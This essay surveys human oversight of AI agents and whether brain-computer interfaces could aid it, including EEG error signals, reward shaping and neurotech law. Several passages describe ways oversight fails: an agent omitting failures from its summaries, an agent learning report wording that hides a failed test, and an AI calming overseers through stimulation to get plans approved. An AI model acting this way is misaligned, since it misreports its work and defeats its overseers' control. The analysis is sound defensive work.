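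Users who rely on the classifier depend on its judgment, because the actions it allows go ahead without human review. It is also a Claude model, so it might share some of the agent's blind spots. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns decisions to the user, who must then judge a difficult situation in a session they may not have been following. Anthropic still recommends that people review actions themselves when the stakes are high, though they will have had less practice at this than before.

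Other aids try to keep the person involved. Mitchell and colleagues list several:

- asking reviewers to record their own view before they see the agent's
- grouping related actions so that a reviewer can judge a finished piece of work
- planting known errors to test whether reviewers are still paying attention
- rotating reviewers and giving them breaks
- having people regularly do the task without AI

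Most of these measures come from research on older kinds of automation, and their value for AI agents is largely untested. They also have drawbacks. Early evidence suggests that users dislike systems that make them think before accepting an answer, and an employer could use records of missed errors to punish people. Summaries save reading time, but an agent summarizing its own work may leave out its failures, so someone has to compare a sample of summaries with the raw logs.

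The format of an agent's work can matter more for oversight than the agent's strength. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) points out that a coding agent whose work comes with tests and a list of changed lines may be easier to verify than a stronger agent that clicks through a website. Its review of agent research up to August 2026 found better evidence that agents can act than that people can verify or undo their actions. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* argues that developers can choose how much autonomy an agent has regardless of its capability, so a team could limit an agent to work that its reviewers can check.

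### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, watch for anomalies, interpret its output, and disregard, override or reverse it. They must also be able to halt the system with a stop button or something similar.

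The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amendment postponed the EU AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as grading students or screening job applicants, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices. An ordinary coding agent usually falls outside both groups.

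Under Article 14, overseers should also stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since warning people about a biased writing assistant didn't stop it from shifting their opinions. Faas and colleagues use a stricter standard from Sterz and colleagues, in which an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. A stop button provides only the power to intervene, even with a faster way to press it. Zhu and Cai likewise warn against treating a takeover button as proof of effective control.

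### A review that takes 300 seconds

In an invented example, a developer reviews a change that an agent has proposed in 300 seconds, spending 120 reading, 177 thinking and 3 giving her verdict. An implant that transmitted the verdict instantly would save 1% of her time, and one that also let her take in the text instantly would save 41%.

| | Reading | Thinking | Verdict | Total (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
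| Keyboard and screen | 120 | 177 | 3 | 300 |
| Instant output | 120 | 177 | 0 | 297 |
| Instant reading and output | 0 | 177 | 0 | 177 |

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Speeding up one part of a job can't save more time than that part took, so once the link is instant, improving it further saves nothing. If a classifier instead handled nine in ten changes and sent her only the rest, she could cover ten times as many changes with her keyboard and screen, but she wouldn't see any problems the classifier missed.

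The implant would speed up a careless review more than a careful one, because the user spends less of the time thinking. Suppose a user approves a command in 2 seconds, spending 1 second glancing at the text, half a second deciding and half a second pressing the key. Instant output would save 25% of that time, and instant reading as well would make the user four times as fast.

The example assumes that reading and thinking are separate, but people do much of their thinking while they read. A write link that conveyed how a program works, and not just its text, could shorten the 177 seconds too. That would require a very different technology, because existing write links carry only a few bits per second of touch or simple shapes.

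### Where a faster link would help

The output channel is a bottleneck, however, for a reviewer who can't easily type or speak. Suppose the reviewer has ALS and wants to send the agent a 15-word correction. With a head-controlled mouse, at 6 words a minute, the correction takes two and a half minutes. At the 56 words a minute that the BrainGate participant averaged with his speech implant, it takes 16 seconds. If reading and thinking still take 297 seconds, the implant cuts the whole review from about seven and a half minutes to a little over five. An able-bodied reviewer who writes long corrections would also save time with an implant, but could get most of that saving by dictating them.

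Emergency stops are the other case, because a fraction of a second can matter once a person has seen the danger. If an agent is sending 20 payments a second by mistake, a link that saves three tenths of a second prevents six of them. Acting on early brain signals also makes more sense for stopping an agent than for commanding it, since a needless pause usually does little harm if the system can halt safely. But if software can recognise the problem, an automatic cut-off will be faster than any person. The link would be most useful when only a human could tell that something was wrong. Most of the delay would then come from noticing the problem, unless the brain's reaction to an error could itself serve as an alarm.

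## Brain signals as a check on AI, and the risks of a two-way link

The brain reacts to a mistake within about a quarter of a second, often before the person responds. A device that detected this reaction could in principle stop an AI system without waiting for a command. It would also record what its user notices and how they feel, which an AI system could use to influence them. A link that stimulates the brain might let the system change those reactions directly.

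### The brain's response to a mistake

An error-related potential is a change in voltage over the middle of the scalp after a person makes a mistake or sees someone else make one. It usually has a short negative peak, a short positive peak and a longer negative tail. People produce it without training or conscious effort.

In *Correcting Robot Mistakes in Real Time Using EEG Signals* (2017), Salazar-Gomez, DelPreto and colleagues used this response to correct a robot. A volunteer wearing an EEG cap sat facing the robot, with one object on each side, and a light indicated the correct one. The robot then reached for one of the objects, and a switch under its arm recorded exactly when the movement began. Software analysed the next 800 milliseconds of EEG and sent the robot a single bit, which made it either carry on or change to the other object.

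When the researchers later analysed the recordings, their software classified about 64% of trials correctly, compared with 56% by chance. But the robot's first choice was right 70% of the time, so it would have picked the right object more often without the volunteer's input. The comparison is a little unfair, because the researchers had tuned the software to miss few errors, even if that meant more false alarms.

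When the robot misread the volunteers' first reaction, their brains produced a second error signal about twice as large as the first. If the robot had started towards the right object and then wrongly switched, software could classify the second signal with 87% accuracy. The system couldn't yet use these second signals live, but according to MIT News, the team expected accuracy above 90% once it could.

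Some recent results are better. In *Decoding Error-Related Potentials under Multisensory Feedback with Varying Congruency* (Liu, Yin and colleagues, 2026), 12 people watched a computer-controlled figure move through a maze and pressed a button whenever it went against an arrow. Software distinguished errors from correct moves from brain signals with 82% accuracy when people had only the screen to guide them. Accuracy rose to 91% when a tone and a vibration also indicated whether the move was right. Misleading tones removed the benefit of adding sound.

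These figures probably overstate how well the software detects errors. Liu and colleagues analysed the EEG around the button press for errors, but around the figure's arrival at a junction for correct moves, when nobody pressed anything. The software may therefore have partly learned to recognise the brain activity involved in pressing a button. Participants had also just reported every error in the data by hand, so the experiment can't show that the brain signal adds any information beyond the button press.

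The 2017 system was also no faster than a button. A person ready to press a button can usually do so within about half a second of seeing a mistake, whereas the software needed 800 milliseconds of EEG. A decoder that needed only the first 300 milliseconds might be faster, but it would have less data to use.

Overseeing an AI agent adds a timing problem, because these decoders need a cue for when to start analysing brain signals. A switch under the robot's arm provided that cue, but a person reading an agent's report may realise in the third paragraph that the first one was wrong. Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*, trained a decoder on two people's reactions to a cursor jumping towards or away from a target. It was right 67% of the time for one person and 64% for the other. When the researchers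 ran it continuously, its output fluctuated constantly, not just in response to particular events, so they did not evaluate its accuracy in conversation.

It is also unclear how well the signal distinguishes harmful actions from surprising ones. MIT News reports that the signal grows with the size of the robot's mistake, which would help an AI system tell a serious objection from a minor one. But Mihić Zidar and colleagues describe the similar response to a cursor jump as growing with how much the jump violates the person's expectations. In most of these experiments, the person knew the right answer in advance, so a wrong action was also unexpected. The signal might therefore appear when an AI agent proposes an excellent but unfamiliar plan, and not when it proposes a harmful plan that looks routine.

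### Using error signals as rewards

Developers can also use error signals to train an agent. *Brain Responses During Robot-Error Observation* (2017) describes a 2015 experiment in which researchers used these signals to teach a robotic arm suitable behaviour. Kim (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Neural Feedback for Human-Aligned Robot Control*, tried this with a simulated arm that had to move a can to a goal without hitting obstacles. Software used EEG to estimate the probability that a person had perceived an error, and part of the arm's reward was one minus that probability, so an estimate of 80% gave 0.2.

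Late in training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm rewarded only for finishing the task and penalised for collisions never succeeded, while one with detailed, hand-written rewards succeeded in 54%. Most of the EEG decoders were between 70% and 90% accurate. A signal this unreliable can still train an agent because random errors partly cancel out over many thousands of training steps.

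However, nobody watched this arm while it was learning. Kim replayed recordings from 12 people who had earlier watched a real robot. The experiment therefore shows that noisy error signals can be good enough for training, but not that people would produce useful ones while watching an arm make mistakes for hours.

Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, used the same kind of simulation to find out how much weight the brain signal should get. Their total reward was

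task reward + α × (0.5 − p),

where a larger α gives the brain signal more influence.

| α | Success rate | Average collisions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no brain signal) | 22% | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 33% | 3.0 |
| 0.2 | 30% | 3.7 |
| 0.3 | 37% | 2.4 |
| 0.4 | 26% | 3.4 |
| 0.5 | 14% | 1.9 |

Results varied a lot between runs, so the smaller differences mean little. But at the highest weight, the arm had the fewest successes and the fewest collisions. Kim and colleagues think it had become too cautious. This makes sense, because an arm that does very little makes few errors for people to react to.

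### False alarms and unseen errors

Alarms are much less reliable for a useful AI agent than in the robot experiment, where errors were common, because most of the agent's actions are harmless. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful. A detector raises an alarm for 80% of the harmful actions and, by mistake, for 10% of the harmless ones. That makes 8 real alarms and 99 false ones, so only 7.5% of the alarms are real.

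If 300 of the 1,000 actions were errors, as in the robot experiment, the same detector would raise 240 real alarms and 70 false ones, so 77% of its alarms would be real. With only 10 harmful actions, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 0.8% for even half the alarms to be real.

False alarms do less damage if each one only pauses the agent while the user checks. At 10 seconds each, 107 checks take about 18 minutes. The second error signal could shorten this, because a user who sees the agent pause for no reason may react to that too. If this reaction cancelled 85% of the false alarms and wrongly cancelled 15% of the real ones, about 22 alarms would remain, 7 of them real.

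But an error signal from the brain saves the user less work than an ordinary alarm such as a smoke detector, which works while people sleep. The brain signal appears only if the user is watching and perceives the error, so the user has to watch all 1,000 actions to produce the 8 real alarms.

Testers refused only 13.6% of the commands Anthropic planted. If overseers notice the same share of harmful actions, they will notice one or two of the 10. The detector would then catch about one of those and flag about one of the others by chance, leaving about eight without an alarm. A better electrode would not help much, because the person's brain would produce no error signal for actions they hadn't noticed were harmful.

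The signal could do better than a button in one way. Salazar-Gomez and colleagues write that it can appear when a person recognises an error unconsciously. If so, some of the testers who approved a dangerous command may have produced an error signal anyway. Researchers could test this by repeating the experiment with EEG and checking for the signal in people who approve the planted command. If these people don't produce it, the signal would add little for someone who can easily press a button.

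### Monitoring the overseer's attention

A device could instead monitor whether the overseer is paying attention, which doesn't require them to notice a particular error. If their attention lapsed, the agent could slow down or a colleague could take over.

Mihić Zidar and colleagues tested something close to this with two people. They trained a decoder to distinguish ten-second periods of mental subtraction from periods of rest, and it was right 68% of the time for one person and 81% for the other. Each person then competed in a spelling contest run by an AI voice. As the words got harder, the decoder's estimate of mental workload rose clearly for one person, but the rise was not significant for the other.

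The study was a small pilot, and workload isn't the same as attention to the AI. An overseer who is thinking about a complicated holiday instead of an agent's log may also have a high workload. Planting known errors tests more directly whether the overseer is paying attention, but it checks only occasionally. A brain monitor could run all the time, if the overseer were willing to give an employer a record of their brain activity.

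The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that funds early-stage technology, has a project on using BCIs for oversight. The project's stated aim, given in *Scoping Brain-Computer Interfaces for AI Safety* (Burns), is to examine whether BCIs could support real-time oversight and faster intervention within five years, and to draw up a research roadmap. The description gives no results. The project is part of a broader effort, and the institute's *Neurotechnology Workshop* page calls advanced neurotechnology a "possible AI defense strategy". *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) reports on a two-day meeting of about 60 researchers, entrepreneurs and funders. Much of it concerned whole brain emulation (running a working copy of a brain as software), and BCIs were one approach among several.

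### Why the overseer has to be independent

An overseer's approval is evidence that an AI system is behaving well only if the overseer would have objected to bad behaviour. If the AI can produce approval whatever it does, the approval carries no information, even if the overseer is intelligent and well informed and has a stop button. Likewise, a thermostat can't control a room's temperature if the heater blows straight onto its thermometer, which will read 20 degrees while the room stays cold.

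*Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) discusses this as a matter of self-control, one of the four conditions for effective oversight it takes from Sterz and colleagues. Overseers lose self-control if they are exhausted or drunk, or if someone controls what they do by threatening them. A write link controlled by the AI under review could have the same effect as a threat, but the overseer might not know about it. This is why Shulman objects to connecting people's brains to an AI they don't trust.

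An AI could weaken an overseer's independence without stimulating the brain. *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation* (2026) describes a system that uses EEG to estimate how satisfied a user is with an image, then uses that estimate to guide further image generation. This could help someone who can't speak or type, and generating images that please the user does little harm.

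The same method would be dangerous if applied to an agent's reports. Suppose an agent can describe its work in five ways, only one of which makes it obvious that a test failed. That description triggers an error signal in the overseer, so the system learns to prefer the other four. The error signals stop and the overseer feels reassured, but the test still fails. This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone, because the system favours whatever gets the best response.

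Kim's reward of 1 − p creates the same incentive. An agent can raise it by making fewer errors or by making errors that people don't perceive. Feedback typed on a keyboard has this problem too, but people can think before they press a key, and they don't usually rate an agent several times a second. A developer who wants to use error signals as a check should therefore keep those signals out of the agent's training and hide them from the agent.

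### What stimulation can do to mood and choice

Doctors already influence the brain with deep brain stimulation, in which implanted electrodes deliver regular pulses, most often to treat Parkinson's disease. *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay on AI and neural interfaces, notes that constant stimulation can change mood and thinking as a side effect. Newer adaptive devices adjust the pulses based on the brain activity they record, and researchers have used them to treat depression.

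Stimulation can also produce an urge to act. In 2009, Michel Desmurget and colleagues reported on seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeon stimulated part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the head, patients wanted to move a limb or speak. Stronger stimulation made them believe they had moved or spoken, although their muscles had not moved.

These effects are broad or simple. Raising someone's mood or making them want to move a hand is very different from making them believe that a particular contract is safe to sign. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* argues that no practical obstacle separates treating a mood disorder from "nudging" people's decisions, but its example of treating depression shows only that stimulation can affect mood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that an AI might steer a person's choices within milliseconds, before the person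 was aware of it, but this is also conjecture, at least for choices as complex as whether to approve an AI's plan.

Even so, a change in mood might be enough to weaken oversight. Reviewers who feel unusually calm may reject fewer plans, which would let an AI get more of them approved without persuading anyone. Today's write links can't convey much detail, but that offers little protection, because making someone calmer might only require changing one setting, such as a voltage.

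Adaptive devices could also cause harm without anyone intending it. A conventional stimulator keeps the settings a doctor chose, whereas a learning controller keeps changing them. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* warns that the controller's behaviour could drift from what doctors had tested, and that neither the patient nor the doctor could find out why it chose a particular setting. The essay proposes setting limits on voltage, frequency and pulse width that the controller can't exceed without a clinical review, and storing earlier versions that doctors could restore.

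### Security and control of updates

Many implants use wireless connections and receive software updates, so an attacker might be able to reach them without touching the patient. The two main dangers are that someone could steal brain recordings or change how a device stimulates the brain. Security researchers call the second danger "brainjacking" and have analysed it for deep brain stimulators. According to *Superintelligence, Superintimate*, regulators increasingly treat cybersecurity as a basic safety requirement for networked medical devices.

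Heart implants show that this is a practical problem. In 2017, the FDA announced a software update for about 465,000 pacemakers in the United States because security flaws could have let someone change their settings. The agency knew of no patients harmed by an attack. Patients had to go to a clinic for the update, which slowed delivery but meant that a doctor was present if something went wrong.

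Encryption and passwords keep strangers out, but they don't protect users from the company that makes the device. An update could change how much weight a decoder gives to its language model, which assistant it connects to, or what data it sends to the company, and the user has no easy way to check. Refusing updates is also risky because they fix security flaws, and they can bring large improvements, as Noland Arbaugh found.

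A brain-interface company's ties to AI developers matter for oversight. Neuralink has ties to Grok, and Merge Labs to OpenAI. If an overseer used an implant to supervise an AI system from an affiliated company, the implant would depend on people with a stake in the AI's success. Companies also increasingly use AI to write their code, so an AI system could help write the software for its own overseer's implant. An independent supplier and outside review of each update would reduce these risks.

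### What the law covers

UNESCO adopted a non-binding recommendation on neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers devices from design to disposal and addresses companies and research organisations as well as governments (Inside Privacy, *UNESCO Adopts First Global Framework on Neurotechnology Ethics*). Its principles include freedom of thought, which UN News (2025) describes as people keeping control over their mind and body. The UK National Commission for UNESCO (2026) lists surveillance and coercion among the dangers, and both would matter to an employee whose job required a brain monitor.

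Dafna Feinholz, UNESCO's head of bioethics, said of neurotechnology that "Humans have to be in the loop". She was talking about governing neurotechnology itself, so her remark doesn't settle whether people should supervise other AI systems through a brain link.

Chile went further in 2021 by amending its constitution to protect brain activity and the information derived from it. Its Supreme Court applied the amendment in 2023, after Guido Girardi, a former senator who had promoted it, sued the American company Emotiv for storing his brain data from an EEG headset he had bought. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told Chilean authorities to examine the device. The ruling shows that a user can enforce the protection against a foreign company. But the headset only recorded brain activity, so the court did not have to decide when a device influences its user too much.

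Five US states have passed laws on neural data. Pluribus News' *States race to protect your brain waves as neurotech goes mainstream* lists Colorado and California in 2024, Connecticut and Montana in 2025, and Vermont in 2026. The first four amended existing privacy laws. Montana, for example, extended its law on genetic information, according to LexisNexis' *Legislation Regulating Neural Data Picks Up Steam*.

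Risk Management Magazine's *State of Mind* (2026) explains that California's law covers measurements of activity in the brain, spinal cord and other nerves. Consumers can limit a company's use of such data to what it reasonably needs to provide the service they asked for. The law excludes data that a company infers from other sources, so it would not cover an AI's guess about a user's mood based on typing speed. The four earlier laws define neural data differently, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The “Neural Data” Goldilocks Problem*, so a company could have different obligations for the same device in different states.

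These privacy laws in Colorado, California and Montana protect brain data but leave the AI that uses it largely unregulated, according to Sean Pauzauskie in a KFF Health News report. Pauzauskie is medical director of the Neurorights Foundation, which campaigns for such protections. A company could comply with these laws, obtain the user's consent, and still train an AI on which messages produce the calmest response.

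The Vermont Legislature's *No. 101* (2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of influence, by recognising a right to protection from unauthorised manipulation of brain activity. It also recognises freedom of thought and a right to change one's mind about using neurotechnology. "Unauthorised" may be an important limit, since an overseer who had agreed to a write link might find it hard to prove that a particular influence went beyond the agreement. Ungovr's *Vermont* adds that the same act requires disclosure when AI is used to deliver health and human services, though this requirement doesn't make anyone responsible for overseeing the AI.

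Some bills would make rights easier to enforce. Cooley's *Your Brain, Their Rules* (2026) notes that two Illinois bills would let individuals sue companies themselves.

None of these measures sets rules for a person who oversees an AI system through a neural link. Even Article 14 of the EU's AI Act doesn't specifically require that the system be unable to act directly on overseers' brains, presumably because legislators were thinking of people working at screens.

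### Fiduciary duties

Bhattacharjee and colleagues argue that privacy law is not enough because it mainly controls who sees data, and a device could still push its user towards decisions that benefit someone else. They propose that AI in neural devices should owe its users fiduciary duties, like those doctors owe patients and lawyers owe clients. The law imposes such duties when one party has power over another who can't easily check what that party is doing.

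A duty of loyalty would forbid a speech implant from favouring a sponsor's product when it suggests a word. A duty of care would require it to work competently, for example by asking the user to clarify when their meaning is unclear. A duty of confidentiality would stop it from passing on information about the user's mood. Bhattacharjee and colleagues want developers to build these three duties into the system through training and a "guardian model", backed by legislation and outside supervision.

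This proposal would protect an overseer's judgement more than the other legal proposals, because it covers influence as well as data. An implant that was loyal to its user could not secretly help the AI under review. But disloyalty could be harder to prove in an implant than in a lawyer, whose letters and files a court can examine, because a slight change in stimulation might leave no evidence that anyone could interpret. The guardian model might also miss the same problems as the main model, just as Anthropic's classifier might miss the same problems as its agent.

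A fiduciary also serves one person, while oversight often protects others. Suppose a bank employee supervises a trading agent and would earn a bonus if the agent made a dangerous trade. An implant loyal to the employee might help them approve the trade. The employer or the law would still have to make sure the employee was doing the job for the right reasons.

### Local processing, read-only devices and an off switch

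Supporters of neural interfaces can reply that good design would prevent much of this. *Superintelligence, Superintimate* proposes that an implant, or a unit close to it, should decode brain signals itself and send out only commands. Commands are a tiny fraction of what an implant records, so nearly all of the data could stay inside the device, and someone who intercepted the wireless signal would get cursor movements rather than brain recordings. The company could still change this with an update, so the protection depends on who controls the software.

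The essay also suggests limiting commercial devices to brain areas that produce movement, unless patients consent to more. It argues that this would leave private thoughts untouched because they lie elsewhere. That is too optimistic, because Kunz and colleagues decoded some inner speech from the motor cortex. But Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who worry about mental privacy, acknowledge that today's systems can't read arbitrary thoughts without a lot of cooperation and training from the user.

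A read-only device removes the most direct danger, but an AI that received the user's brain responses could still use them to choose what to show on a screen. Read-only devices are therefore much safer when the decoding is local and the AI never receives those responses. An error detector, for example, could decode the signals locally and send the agent only a pause command. The agent could learn a little from the timing of the pauses, but no more than it could from a person using a stop button.

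A physical switch that cuts the power is better than a button in an app because it works even if the software is faulty or someone has tampered with it. However, a person whose judgement the AI had altered might see no reason to use the switch, and a paralysed person might be unable to reach it. It would be sensible for a colleague without an implant to hold a second switch and turn the overseer's link off at regular times, even if nothing seemed wrong. Patients who depend on stimulation to control a tremor or depression couldn't follow such a schedule without their symptoms returning, which is a good reason not to use the same device for treatment and for overseeing AI.
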